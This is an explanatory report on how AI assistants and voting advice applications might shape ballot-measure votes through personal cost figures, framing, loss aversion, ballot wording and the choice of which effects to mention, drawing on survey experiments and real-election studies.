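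Some of this stubbornness could be reasonable. Suppose a driver is 90% sure that she will lose, and the prediction is equally reliable for winners and losers. If a source that is right five times in six predicts that she will win, her estimate of winning should rise from 10% to about 36%, so she should still expect to lose. This can't explain why people gave more weight to bad news, but it makes a low conversion rate weak evidence of bias. *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), the published version of the study, is more cautious and lists distrust and uncertainty alongside motivated reasoning as possible explanations.

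A later reanalysis supports the main result but not all of the detail. Rivers, Woerman and Yassin (2023), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion (2022)*, compared people just above and just below the break-even point, who had nearly identical finances but received opposite messages. In their preferred analysis, hearing "win" made people about 23 percentage points more likely to believe that they would not lose, close to the original estimate of 27. The dataset recorded the wrong message for 56 people (1.8%), which made little difference. Using a better-specified model, Rivers and colleagues could not confirm the original finding that supporters of the protests were harder to convince, though they found that people who already accepted the tax were much easier to convince than everyone else.

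French respondents were much more resistant than the Germans in the study by Behringer and colleagues, where only 15% found their figure implausible. The timing probably explains part of this, since the French survey followed months of protest. The questionnaire also introduced its first reform as something the government was studying, to capture distrust of the government. French respondents saw only "win" or "lose", whereas the Germans saw an amount in euros next to their own guess. These surveys don't show how much voters would trust the same figure from an AI assistant. Voters may see the assistant as more independent than a ministry, or they may suspect the company behind it.

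Party loyalty also matters, but its effect varies by country. In Ontario and Saskatchewan, supporters of Canada's Liberal Party, which had introduced the tax, were three to eight times as likely to support it as Conservative Party supporters, and seeing the rebate figure did not narrow the gap. In Germany, seeing the current cost made supporters of both governing and opposition parties more accepting. Seeing the projected cost reduced support most among governing-party supporters, perhaps because their support was higher to begin with.

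### From surveys to real votes

None of these experiments recorded a vote. Respondents answered within minutes of seeing a figure, with no opposing campaign to tell them it was wrong or incomplete. The experiments also didn't cover rent caps, school bonds or sales taxes, which people may approach differently. Renters, for example, know what rent they pay, so they may have fewer mistakes to correct.

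There is less evidence from actual votes, and it cannot isolate the effect of a personal figure. Douenne and Fabre cite a survey taken after a Swiss vote, in which people with more cars were less favourable to a carbon tax. This is consistent with self-interest, but people who own several cars may also differ in their politics. They also cite research on carbon tax referendums in Washington State, which attributed most of the support to ideology and found that support can fall sharply once a campaign begins. Polls had overestimated support for those measures. A figure that moves opinion by 4.5 points in a survey taken outside a campaign could therefore have a smaller effect by election day.

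Experience with a policy sometimes changes support for it, as an accurate personal figure can. Behringer and colleagues cite Stockholm's congestion charge, which became more popular after it started and people's worries about its cost faded. But in their own survey, three years after Germany's carbon price began, most people still had the cost wrong. In Canada, the rebates failed to win lasting support partly because "people just didn't see it", as an interviewee in *Tenuous (in)stability?* put it.

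Even the full survey effect would be small across an electorate while few people use chatbots. In the US, 8% of adults used them for information about the 2026 elections. If the same share of voters saw a figure that raised support by 4.5 points, the overall result would move by less than 0.4 points, which would matter only in a very close vote. The effect would grow with use, though, and an assistant would choose the same year for its figure for millions of people.

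### Whether a change of opinion proves steering

People's opinions changed after they saw a personal figure, but that alone doesn't show whether the answer steered them or informed them, since either could change opinions. The pattern of changes is more informative. An answer that steered people would probably push most of them the same way, whatever they had believed before. In the German experiments, people became more supportive of the tax if it cost less than they had thought and less supportive if it cost more. Those who had guessed their future cost roughly right hardly changed their views. For the current price, the estimated effect on accurate guessers was slightly positive but too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

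Information is meant to correct mistakes, and withholding it is not neutral either. When 70% of households would gain from a tax but only 14% know it, an assistant that refuses to give a figure leaves in place an error that helps the tax's opponents. When most people underestimate a measure's future cost, the same refusal helps the measure's supporters.

This defence works for the voter who receives the figure, but it doesn't justify the choice of which mistake to correct. Behringer and colleagues suggest that information campaigns about current costs could build support for carbon pricing. The information would be accurate, but the government would have chosen the year that favoured its policy. An assistant that always reports the current year's cost would favour the policy in the same way, even if unintentionally. Giving the cost for both years, and saying which one is a forecast, would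 remove most of this problem.

A harder objection is that an answer that gives only the voter's own gain or loss may lead her to judge the measure by that alone, even if she would otherwise have cared more about homelessness or the climate. Political scientists have long disagreed about how much self-interest drives opinions on policy. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer conclude that people care about their own income first. Douenne and Fabre estimate that believing you will gain from the tax raises approval by about 40 percentage points, but that believing it will help the environment raises approval just as much, and believing it is fair to the poor adds about 27 points.

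Bohmann and colleagues also found both motives. Support was about 32 points lower among people who thought the scheme burdened their own household too heavily, and nearly 25 points lower among those who thought it burdened the poor too heavily. Showing how each income group would fare raised support by 6.5 points when the scheme gave most of the money back. Even this increase partly reflected self-interest, because it was largest among people who placed themselves in the bottom two-fifths of incomes and too small to be sure of among those who placed themselves at the top.

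The experiments provide little evidence about whether a personal figure makes self-interest more prominent. In the study by Behringer and colleagues, the comparison group had also just guessed its own costs, so both groups were thinking about money and any effect of that would cancel out. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's control group had heard nothing about its own costs, so the half-point drop they found may combine the effects of learning the amount and being led to think about it. A cleaner test would show the figure to people who already know it and compare them with people who have not been asked about money at all. If the first group judged more selfishly, learning the amount could not be the reason.

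Also showing voters the effects on other people is an obvious remedy, with mixed results so far. It did not soften the average reaction to a personal cost in Germany or the United States, though it did soften the reaction of well-off Germans. In Bohmann and colleagues' experiment, explaining how the generous scheme worked and showing its effects on rich and poor together raised support from about 40% to a narrow majority, the best result for that scheme. Adding the personal figure did not raise support further.

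Unlike all of these respondents, the renter asked what the measure would do to her, so an answer about her money addresses a concern she already has. If a voter asks only "What does this measure do?" and the assistant opens with a dollar figure for her household, the assistant has chosen to emphasize self-interest.

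## How wording and presentation change votes

An assistant that has worked out the right figure still has to put it into words. Take the $90 a year that Colorado's Proposition 121 would save a renter with $60,000 of taxable income, if the tax rate would otherwise be 4.55%. The assistant could call it:

- $90 a year
- $7.50 a month
- about 25 cents a day
- 3.3% of her state income tax bill
- 0.15% of her taxable income
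- $90 that she will lose if the measure fails

These are equivalent frames, because anyone who knows her income and tax bill can calculate each one from the others. A voter can't calculate one emphasis frame from another, as with "Proposition 121 cuts the income tax" and "Proposition 121 shrinks tax refunds in surplus years".

In practice, whether two frames are equivalent depends on what the reader knows. A voter can tell that "3.3% of your state income tax" means $90 only if she knows that her bill is $2,730. Otherwise, it sounds much larger than "0.15% of your income", which is the same $90. Putting the dollar amount next to the percentage solves this problem.

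### Why a loss weighs more than a gain

The last item on the list differs from the others because it describes the same $90 as a loss. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. They called this loss aversion. In 1992 they published a formula for the subjective value *v* of gaining or losing *x* dollars:

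**gain: v = x^0.88**

**loss: v = −2.25 × x^0.88**

The exponent is below 1, so each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 is the extra weight on losses. For the renter's $90:

- "You save $90 if it passes": 90^0.88 ≈ 52.4
- "You lose $90 if it fails": −2.25 × 52.4 ≈ −118

The units are arbitrary, but the ratio suggests that the warning would move her more than twice as much as the promise, though only if she came to think of the tax cut as already hers. A voter who regards her current tax bill as normal may see a missed saving rather than a loss, however the assistant phrases it. The numbers in the formula are also medians from 25 graduate students choosing between hypothetical gambles, so they are more useful for illustrating the idea than for predicting a vote.

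The formula doesn't predict how the renter would respond to "25 cents a day", because the effect depends on whether she adds up the days. If she felt each monthly $7.50 as a separate gain, the twelve together would be worth about 71, more than the 52.4 for a single $90. But people often dismiss very small amounts, which is why sellers like to quote a price per day.

Loss aversion also gives people a reason to prefer current law. Suppose a measure saves the renter $90 in tax but takes away a benefit worth $40 to her. She would be $50 better off, yet by the formula she would vote against it, because any loss above about $36 outweighs a $90 gain.

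Listing gains and losses separately matters for the same reason. In a surplus year, Proposition 121 would save the renter $90 in tax and reduce her refund by $128, on the rough assumption that refunds are equal. By the formula, an answer that reports only the net loss of $38 has a value of −55.3. One that lists both amounts has a value of 52.4 − 160.9 = −108.5, almost twice as bad. The itemised answer is more informative, but it may also make her more likely to vote "no".

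Ballot wording can strengthen this preference for existing law. Barber and colleagues reported in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* (2017) that mentioning the status quo made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to vote to keep it. An assistant has to describe the current law so the voter understands what a "no" vote means, but it can avoid mentioning that law more often or more warmly than the proposed one.

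### Experiments on ballot wording

Rossier (2021), in *Voter experience and ballot language framing effects*, came close to testing two equivalent descriptions of a tax. The experiment showed each of 502 participants one of two descriptions of a tax increase for public education. Sixty percent supported an increase of "one cent per dollar", and a third supported "a 22 percent increase", according to *Ballot measures* (2022), a summary of research for reporters from The Journalist's Resource.

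The two descriptions match if the existing tax is about 4.5 cents on the dollar. A participant who didn't know the existing rate couldn't convert one into the other, and a hasty reader might have taken 22% for the new rate. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the roughly 27-point gap. Rossier's other question, about religion and public money, gave inconclusive results.

Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann of Utah State University tested how emphasis frames affect votes by showing 828 people a ballot question about same-sex marriage. Some saw the title "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" and others saw "Protect Marriage". About 39% voted "yes" under the first title and slightly more than 50% under the second, enough to reverse the result, according to *State ballot questions and the power of wording* (The Journalist's Resource).

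However, the titles mainly affected whether people voted on the question or abstained. Few people switched sides, and the titles had little or no effect on people with a college education. An auditor who looked only for voters moving from "yes" to "no" would miss most of an effect like this.

More detail can also win votes. Braidwood (2018), in *You Want to Spend My Money How?*, found that tax measures received substantially more support when the text was more specific about how the government would spend the money, and that people felt more certain about where it would go. This detail is useful to voters, but an assistant could easily describe one side of a measure in more detail than the other. It would favour "no" if it stated a renter's tax to the dollar but described the benefits only as "public services", and "yes" if it spent a paragraph on new classrooms but described the cost only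 as "a small tax increase".

The best evidence from real elections comes from Texas. A 2019 law requires every school bond proposition to include the words "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE". Bonds proposed by cities and other local governments don't need the phrase, so researchers could use them for comparison. Heller and Lyon (2026), in *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment*, studied 5,053 bond elections between 2012 and 2024. After the change, school bonds lost 7.5 points of vote share relative to other bonds, and their passage rate fell by 9.1 points.

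The whole effect came from November elections, where school bonds lost 12.5 points of vote share and their passage rate fell by 22.8 points. Voters at other times of year are older, and Texas law shields homeowners aged 65 and over from these tax increases, so these voters had less reason to react to the phrase. They also tend to be better informed, which gave them more to weigh against it.

The new wording first appeared on ballots in 2020, so the pandemic might have turned voters against schools at the same time. Heller and Lyon tested this by comparing the results with North Carolina, where school bonds and other bonds followed the same wording rules. With that comparison, the estimated loss of vote share grew slightly, to 8.4 points.

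Even this evidence can't show that wording decided a particular election. Craig Burnett, a political scientist who studies ballot language, made this point in The Daily Signal's *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*. Nobody can run the same election twice, so researchers can only infer the effect, and the inference is safest when the result was close.

### When voters have other information

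Burnett and Vladimir Kogan ran a survey experiment with 6,101 respondents in the summer of 2010. They chose same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion, issues on which most people's opinions should have been hard to shift. Changing the ballot text still shifted votes, but the wording mattered much less for respondents who also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side.

An administrative failure in California that autumn allowed a similar comparison in a real election. Courts had ordered changes to the ballot language of two propositions, but Fresno County failed to make them, so its voters saw the old wording while the rest of the state saw the new. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (2015) uses this failure to measure the effect of the wording. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about allocating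 tax revenue. The difference was not statistically significant on Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global-warming law and attracted a vigorous campaign. The wording may still have had a small effect there, and with only two propositions, the contrast could be due to their different subjects rather than the campaign.

Many measures get as little attention as Proposition 22. Of the 167 statewide measures in 2018, 30.5% attracted no campaign spending and did not concern a social or moral issue. The Journalist's Resource reports that more than half of the Arkansas voters researchers interviewed a week or two before the 2014 and 2016 elections did not know there would be any measures on the ballot. A voter who asks an assistant about an obscure measure may read nothing else about it except the ballot. The assistant's wording would then influence votes most on the measures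 that journalists and campaigns are least likely to scrutinise.

The length of the ballot matters too. Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson studied San Diego County elections from 1992 to 2002, comparing precincts that listed the contests in different orders. Voters who had already made many decisions were more likely to abstain or choose the status quo. Augenblick and Nicholson estimated that the "no" vote on propositions would have been 3.2 points lower, on average, at the top of the ballot, and that 24 propositions that failed would have passed there. A Californian who asks a chatbot about all 14 propositions in one sitting may tire in the same way, and an assistant could reduce the effect by letting her start with the ones she cares about.

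### Whether plain language favours "yes"

Most people who work on ballots want simpler wording. The Center for Civic Design, a nonprofit that works on election materials, reports in *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* that people vote faster, vote more accurately and skip fewer questions when the language is plain. Voters told the Center they worried that complicated questions were a deliberate trick.

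Plain wording may also help measures pass. Shulman, Sweitzer and colleagues (2022) recruited 240 registered voters in Ohio for two laboratory studies, reported in *Predicting Vote Choice and Election Outcomes from Ballot Wording*. The studies used a total of 64 real statewide measures with no campaign spending. Participants voted for or against each measure or abstained, then reread it and rated how easy it was to understand. The researchers gauged the difficulty of each measure by how often its words appear in Google's collection of digitised books. Measures with more common words felt easier to read, and measures that felt easier got more support. This held after the researchers accounted for how familiar, interesting and important a separate group of voters found each measure.

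The laboratory vote matched the real result for 55 of the 64 measures, or 86%. That is only nine percentage points better than predicting that every measure would pass, since 49 of them (77%) did.

The studies have bigger limitations. They compared different proposals rather than different wordings of the same proposal, so measures with common words may have been more popular for other reasons. Participants also rated the wording after voting, and those who liked a measure may have remembered it as easier. In the second study, common words were associated with lower support after controlling for perceived ease, which offset at least part of their advantage. The expected pattern did not appear when the researchers used Flesch scores, which are based on word and sentence length.

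An earlier experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael varied the wording while keeping the policy the same. As Shulman and colleagues describe it, the advantage for "yes" came from people with no opinion, who were more likely to support the policy when it was worded simply. Among people who already had an opinion, simple wording raised support from those in favour and lowered it among those against, because it helped them recognise a policy they liked or disliked.

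Assistants should still write clearly, because confusing text has its own bias. It leads people to vote "no" or skip the question, and it keeps people from recognizing a measure they would oppose. If confusion was reducing a measure's support, some of the extra support for a clear version corrects an existing tilt towards "no", but the Ohio studies can't show how much.

A better remedy is to make both choices equally easy to understand. The Center for Civic Design recommends explaining what each vote does. For a Maryland amendment on reproductive freedom, it suggests saying that a vote in favour creates a right and that a vote against leaves current law unchanged. Mentioning current law may attract some votes to "no", and simple words may attract some to "yes", but the two effects may not cancel out. The Center also advises against legal limits based on readability scores, because writers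 in its trials could improve a score without making the text clearer. A developer who trained an assistant to reach a target score would run into the same problem. Unlike a ballot, an assistant can explain what "assessed valuation" means if the renter asks.

### Whether any presentation is neutral

In their work on nudges, Thaler and Sunstein gave a general reason to doubt that neutrality is possible. In one of their examples, a cafeteria manager has to put some food first, and people take more of whatever they see first. Any order therefore affects what they eat, even one left to chance or to the suppliers. Hastings and Cann made the same argument about ballot titles: as long as a measure needs a title, "it will have some frame". An assistant likewise has to choose a unit, an order and a first sentence.

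Thaler and Sunstein went on to argue that, since influence is unavoidable, designers should choose the arrangement that leaves people better off by their own standards. This works reasonably well for pensions, because many workers say they want to save more. It works badly for votes, because the renter has to decide for herself whether Proposition 121 would leave her better off, once she counts refunds, public services and other people. An assistant therefore can't use the argument to justify picking the wording that leads to the "right" vote. But since its wording will influence her anyway, it also can't excuse that influence by saying it only stated the facts.

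Some presentations may also be more slanted than others. Heller and Lyon tested four versions of a hypothetical school bond on 1,485 Texans. One version had no tax warning, one had the state's required phrase, and two added an estimate of the yearly cost for a $100,000 home. The table shows changes in percentage points from the version without a warning.

| Warning | Support for the bond | People who considered property taxes |
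|---|---|---|
| "This is a property tax increase" | −12.0 | +16.2 |
| Same phrase, plus a cost of $1.10 a year | −1.6, too small to be sure of | +28.6 |
| Same phrase, plus a cost of $110 a year | −18.4 | +29.2 |

Both figures made people think about taxes more than the phrase alone did, but only the large one reduced support. The researchers roughly estimated that people who saw the phrase without a figure reacted as if the bond would cost about $68 a year. They were also about 12 points less likely to say they had considered the condition of school buildings. The pattern was similar across political affiliations.

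Heller and Lyon conclude that the vague phrase causes more voting errors when the tax is small and fewer when it is large. This treats the vote people cast after seeing an exact figure as the correct one, which a critic could dispute, since even the detailed versions put the tax in capitals and left out any estimate of the benefits. But answering the nudge argument requires only the weaker claim that the exact figure distorts votes less than the vague phrase does, even if no perfectly neutral version exists. The vague phrase produces the same reaction to a $1.10 bond and a $110 bond, and that reaction can't suit both, whereas a voter who sees the figure can tell the two bonds apart.

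Another reply to Thaler and Sunstein is that an assistant can show several frames together. When the frames are equivalent, this takes one sentence: "You would pay $90 a year less if it passes than if it fails, which is about 25 cents a day or 3.3% of your state income tax." The renter then no longer depends on the assistant's choice of unit. One frame still has to come first, and giving all six would make the answer hard to find, but two or three that make the amount sound both large and small should remove much of the slant.

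Emphasis frames are harder to balance in this way because no complete list of them exists, so somebody has to decide which to include. Endorsements weakened the effect of wording in Burnett and Kogan's experiment, so an assistant could name the main groups on each side and summarise their arguments. If a measure has no campaign, the assistant may have no endorsements to report and would have to write the arguments for each side itself.

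Giving both sides equal space may not give them equal influence. In two surveys covering six issues, Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz gave voters a short argument for or against a ballot measure, or no argument. The Journalist's Resource reports that arguments against a measure reduced support by about 9 to 24 points, while arguments in favour had less effect. On a measure about second-trimester abortion, the argument against it raised opposition by 9.8%, and the argument for it raised support by less than 1%. No one saw both arguments, so the surveys don't show what happens when voters read both. If the imbalance persists, an answer with one sentence for each side would still favour "no". An assistant could give the "yes" side more room to compensate, but it would need to know how much more, and the effect varied widely between issues.

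## Choosing which effects to mention: lessons from voting advice applications

An assistant can't mention every effect of a ballot measure, so it needs a way to choose. The makers of voting advice applications (VAAs) have faced a similar problem since 1989, when the Dutch StemWijzer appeared as a printed questionnaire. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that more than half of voters used a VAA before recent national elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Most VAAs have a fixed list of statements and a published formula, so researchers can change one part and recalculate the advice.

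### How a VAA matches voters with parties

VAA makers start with a long list of policy statements and cut it to 30 or more. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) describes the usual criteria: the statements should deal with important topics, cover many issues and divide the parties. Some makers also let parties veto a statement or negotiate its wording.

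The makers then record where each party stands on each statement, using the party's own answers, its published documents or the judgement of experts. The user responds to the same statements and can often mark the ones she cares about most. A program calculates her distance from each party and ranks the parties from nearest to furthest. One common measure is the city-block distance:

**distance to party j = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|**

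Here *xᵢ* is the user's position on statement *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is party *j*'s position on it, and *wᵢ* is the statement's weight. The name comes from walking through a city laid out as a grid, where the length of a trip is the number of blocks east plus the number of blocks north.

Suppose a voter rates three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and gives them equal weight:

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
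|---|---|---|---|
| The state should cap rents | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| The state should tax high pensions more | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Bars should ban smoking | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Her distance from Party A is 3 + 0 + 0 = 3, and her distance from Party B is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the VAA puts Party A first. Any one of these changes would put Party B first instead:

- The voter marks rents as twice as important. Party A is now 6 away and Party B is 5.
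- The makers leave out the statement on pensions. Party A is 3 away and Party B is 2.
- The makers use straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Party A is still 3 away, but Party B is only about 2.4, because squaring penalises one large disagreement more than several small ones.

### How much the design changes the advice

Walgrave and colleagues measured the effect of leaving statements out. A team of political scientists had drawn up 50 statements for a Belgian VAA, Doe De Stemtest, before the 2007 election, and 1,000 Belgians had responded to all of them. The researchers simulated 500,000 versions of the VAA, each with a random 36 of the 50 statements, and counted how often each party came first.

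The share of people whose best match was the Christian democrats ranged from 5% to 32% across versions. The average was 16%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the share was between 12% and 20% in about two-thirds of versions. That is still a large difference for a party, especially since all 50 statements met the usual criteria and the team had tried to balance them between left and right.

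The full list may itself have been slanted. The socialists were the best match for 39% of people on average but won 16% of the vote. This doesn't prove bias, because people also choose parties for their leaders or their record, and an election result can't show what the right advice would have been. The advice isn't arbitrary either, since *A perfect match?* (2014) found that the Belgian VAA's output resembled the predictions of a simple left-right model of voting.

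Weighting made the choice of statements matter more, because dropping a heavily weighted statement has a larger effect. When Walgrave and colleagues weighted each statement by how much attention a party's manifesto gave the issue, the average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

The formula that matches users to parties matters at least as much as the choice of statements. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) recalculated the advice from the answers of real StemWijzer users. Most would have received different advice if the distance between users and parties had been measured in another way. Of the people who used both StemWijzer and its rival Kieskompas before the 2006 Dutch election, only 43% got the same advice from both.

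### Whether voters follow the advice

These differences would matter little if voters ignored the result. In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants. They reported most results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

| Outcome | All studies | Experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout (odds ratio) | 1.87 | 1.04 |
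| Change of vote choice (odds ratio) | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Knowledge of party positions (correlation) | 0.09 | – |

If 70% of people vote without a VAA, the experimental odds ratio of 1.04 would raise turnout to 71%, while the non-experimental one of 1.87 would raise it to 81%. If 20% would change their vote anyway, the experimental odds ratio of 1.24 would raise that to 24%, and the non-experimental one of 1.44 to 26%. Neither experimental estimate is clearly different from no effect, and the result for knowledge, which rests on four estimates, is also borderline. The turnout estimates probably differ because people who follow politics are more likely both to use a VAA and to vote. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) studied the VAA smartvote, which reached different Swiss cantons at different times. It also found no effect on turnout, and no party clearly benefited,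 though more voters split their ballots between parties.

However, most of the studies of vote choice counted how many people switched parties, which misses voters whom a VAA persuaded to stay with a party they were about to leave. Germann and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with more than 3,000 British voters around the 2024 general election. They sent one group to a VAA and asked the other group the same policy questions without showing any advice, so they knew what advice each voter had received or would have received.

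Voters' preferences moved towards the advice. The effect faded but was still substantial after the election. The advice changed how some undecided voters voted but did not affect turnout. When the researchers analysed the same experiment by counting voters who switched, the effect on party choice disappeared. In the German carbon-price experiments, opposite changes similarly cancelled out and left the average flat. Anyone testing an assistant's influence would therefore need to record which answer each voter received.

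### A VAA for a referendum

VAAs normally match voters with parties, but Stadelmann-Steffen, Rajski and Ruprecht (2023), in *The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation*, built one for a single ballot question, Switzerland's May 2017 vote on a new energy law, which 58.2% of voters approved. During the last week of the campaign, the researchers randomly assigned people in an ongoing survey to use the VAA or not.

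Users moved a slider from 0 (clearly disagree) to 100 (clearly agree) for each of ten statements. They also rated each statement as not important, of average importance or very important, which gave it a weight of 50, 100 or 200. The VAA then showed them a weighted average:

**score = Σ (sᵢ × wᵢ) / Σ wᵢ**

Here *sᵢ* is the user's response to statement *i*. A high score means she is close to a "yes", so responses to statements against the law must count in reverse.

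Nearly half of the respondents had already voted by post. Of the 633 who had not, 326 used the VAA. Among these users, the share intending to vote "yes" rose from 33% before using it to 38% afterwards, and the share intending to vote "no" fell from 25% to 20%. The researchers didn't ask the control group a second time, so asking people the same question twice could have caused part of the change.

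The researchers could compare users of the voting advice application (VAA) with the control group only on whether people had made up their minds. Overall, the VAA made no significant difference. Among people who had been undecided ten weeks before the vote, the published regression implies that 43% of VAA users were still undecided after using it, compared with 52% of the control group. But a matching regression implies that only 46% of the users were undecided just before using it, so most of the gap already existed. The researchers also caution against overrating the effect.

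Users with higher scores were also much more likely to intend to vote "yes". This is weaker evidence of the score's influence than it looks, because the researchers randomised who used the VAA but not what score it gave them. Someone who likes renewable energy would probably get a high score and support the law even if the score had no effect on her.

Five of the ten statements favour the law and five oppose it, yet the average score was 64. The researchers believe that people moved towards "yes" because they discovered that their existing attitudes fitted the law. That may be right, but the fit depended on which attitudes the VAA covered. One opposing statement was that humans are not causing climate change, so the law's measures are unnecessary. A voter who accepts climate science but dislikes the law for its cost would reject this statement and move closer to "yes". If she were neutral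 on the other nine, her score would be 55, or 59 if she marked this one as very important. None of the ten statements covered the cost to her household.

### Four effects on one household

A personal-impact answer resembles a VAA with only two options. Take the renter and the invented county sales tax again. Suppose she would rate four effects from −5 to +5 if she knew about all of them:

| Effect on the renter | Her rating |
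|---|---|
| $100 a year in sales tax | −3 |
| Rent assistance if she falls behind | +2 |
| Fewer people sleeping on the streets near her home | +3 |
| A new shelter on her block | −1 |

With equal weights, the total is +1, slightly in favour of the measure. If the assistant leaves out rent assistance because she might not qualify, the total is −1. If it mentions all four effects but gives the tax double weight, the total is −2. Either change could turn this renter's overall impression from favourable to unfavourable, although hardly anyone decides how to vote by adding up ratings, and another renter would rate the effects differently.

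VAA users often choose the weights themselves. An assistant can influence a voter's weights without asking, through the order and detail of its answer. The renter can partly correct for this because she can see all four effects and decide that rent assistance deserves more thought. But she can't weigh an effect she has never heard of, so leaving one out is usually the more serious fault.

### Rules for choosing effects

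Only some of the criteria for choosing VAA statements apply to ballot measures. VAA makers look for statements that divide the parties, because a statement that every party supports doesn't help rank them. But what a voter most needs to know about a ballot measure may be an effect that nobody disputes, such as the size of a tax.

The simplest rule for an assistant is to report what the official analysis covers. Anyone can check it, and it may include effects that a voter would otherwise miss, such as the smaller refunds under Colorado's Proposition 121. But it deals mainly with government budgets, so for the sales tax it would probably leave out the shelter on the renter's block. An assistant that answered only from the official voter guide might also leave out the shelter, unless a campaign had mentioned it in its printed argument.

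Using the strongest claim from each campaign would fill some of these gaps. Supporters would probably talk about homelessness and opponents about doubling the tax rate. But campaigns pick claims that will win votes, so both may leave out an effect that matters to only a few households. Their claims may also be false, and some measures have no campaign. The Swiss statements also show that giving each side the same number of points does not guarantee a balanced result.

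Ranking effects by size is less objective than it sounds, because it requires a common unit, and dollars would again favour the effects that are easiest to calculate. Uncertain effects are also hard to rank. If the renter has a 4% chance each year of needing $2,000 in rent assistance, the assistance has an expected value of $80 a year, less than the $100 tax. But in a year when she needs it, it is worth 20 times the tax and might keep her in her home.

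An assistant could also cover only what the user asks about. This respects her priorities, and she can ask a follow-up question. But a Coloradan who asked only what Proposition 121 would do to her income tax would have learned about the saving but not the refund. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. A renter who asks "How much will this tax hike cost me?" would hear about costs, while a neighbour with the same income who asks "Will this help with my rent?" would hear about benefits.

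VAA users all respond to the same statements but can weight them differently, which suggests a way to combine these rules. For a ballot measure, a developer or an outside group could publish one list of effects before anyone asks. The publisher could start with the official analysis and add each campaign's main claims after checking them. The assistant would then work out which effects apply to the voter's household, mention them all, and ask which matter most to her. People would still argue about the list, but they could test it as Walgrave and colleagues tested theirs, by removing an item and seeing what changes.

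### VAAs built on language models

A VAA that uses a language model doesn't need a fixed list, which makes it more flexible and harder to check. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which 331 people in Germany used before the 2024 European election. Users could ask anything about the election. They then chose the parties and topics that interested them and responded to ten statements, to which they could add comments or questions. The chatbot explained how their views compared with the parties' positions and ended with a ranking.

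Participants liked the simple language and being able to ask questions. People with less education were more likely to feel informed, which is encouraging because conventional VAAs mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. But people can feel informed without knowing more. The participants were also unusual, since 88% had already used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters. Only 39% responded to all ten statements. Many distrusted the answers because the chatbot did not disclose its sources or how its model had been trained, though most would use a similar chatbot again.

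Letting users choose the topics avoids some of the makers' bias. But two users who choose different topics are in effect taking different tests, so comparing their results can't show whether the chatbot treated them alike.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) makes a stricter comparison by giving a model and a formula the same information. In a survey, 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election stated their positions on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. The researchers gave these numerical answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for. They also ranked the parties with the weighted city-block formula, taking party positions from a survey of experts.

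Gemini and the formula chose the same party for just under 70% of voters. For just over half, Gemini's choice was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. The improvement was largest among people with little education or interest in politics.

The disagreements affected some parties more than others, however. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the formula recommended it to about 19%. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to about 2%, compared with the formula's 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP.

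A match of 70% is higher than the 43% for StemWijzer and Kieskompas, but those VAAs asked different questions, while Gemini and the formula started from identical answers. The formula is not the one correct method, since Louwerse and Rosema showed how much the advice depends on the choice of method. Atkinson and Saproza could not tell whether Gemini placed the parties differently from the experts, used a different rule to combine the issues, or favoured a party that appears often in its training data.

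With a conventional VAA, a critic could find out by looking up the position the makers had recorded for the AfD, changing it and running the calculation again. With Gemini, she can change the question and observe the new answer, but she can't inspect the rule that produced it. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle the matter, because its explanation may not match what determined its choice.

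Developers could keep much of the flexibility by using a published formula for the calculation and the model to explain the statements and the result. For a ballot measure, the model could explain effects from a published list, with a record of which ones it mentioned to each voter. If the renter's answer left out rent assistance, she could see it on the list and ask why it was left out.

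## What conversations with chatbots do to voters

Ballots and conventional voting advice applications (VAAs) show every voter the same text, while a chatbot answers each voter's own questions and lets the voter respond. Some researchers have built chatbots to inform voters and others have instructed chatbots to persuade them, with very different results.

### A chatbot version of the official guide

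In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran the experiment closest to the renter's situation. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters online and assigned each voter one of three propositions on that November's ballot. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let cities extend rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the participants received the official voter guide's pages on their proposition. The other half received BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on a small OpenAI model and drew its answers from the same pages, so the groups differed only in how they got the information.

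Participants then answered five multiple-choice questions with the guide or the chatbot open, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, and their answers were on the first page or two of the guide. The other three were in-depth, and their answers came later in the guide, in the official analysis or the campaigns' arguments.

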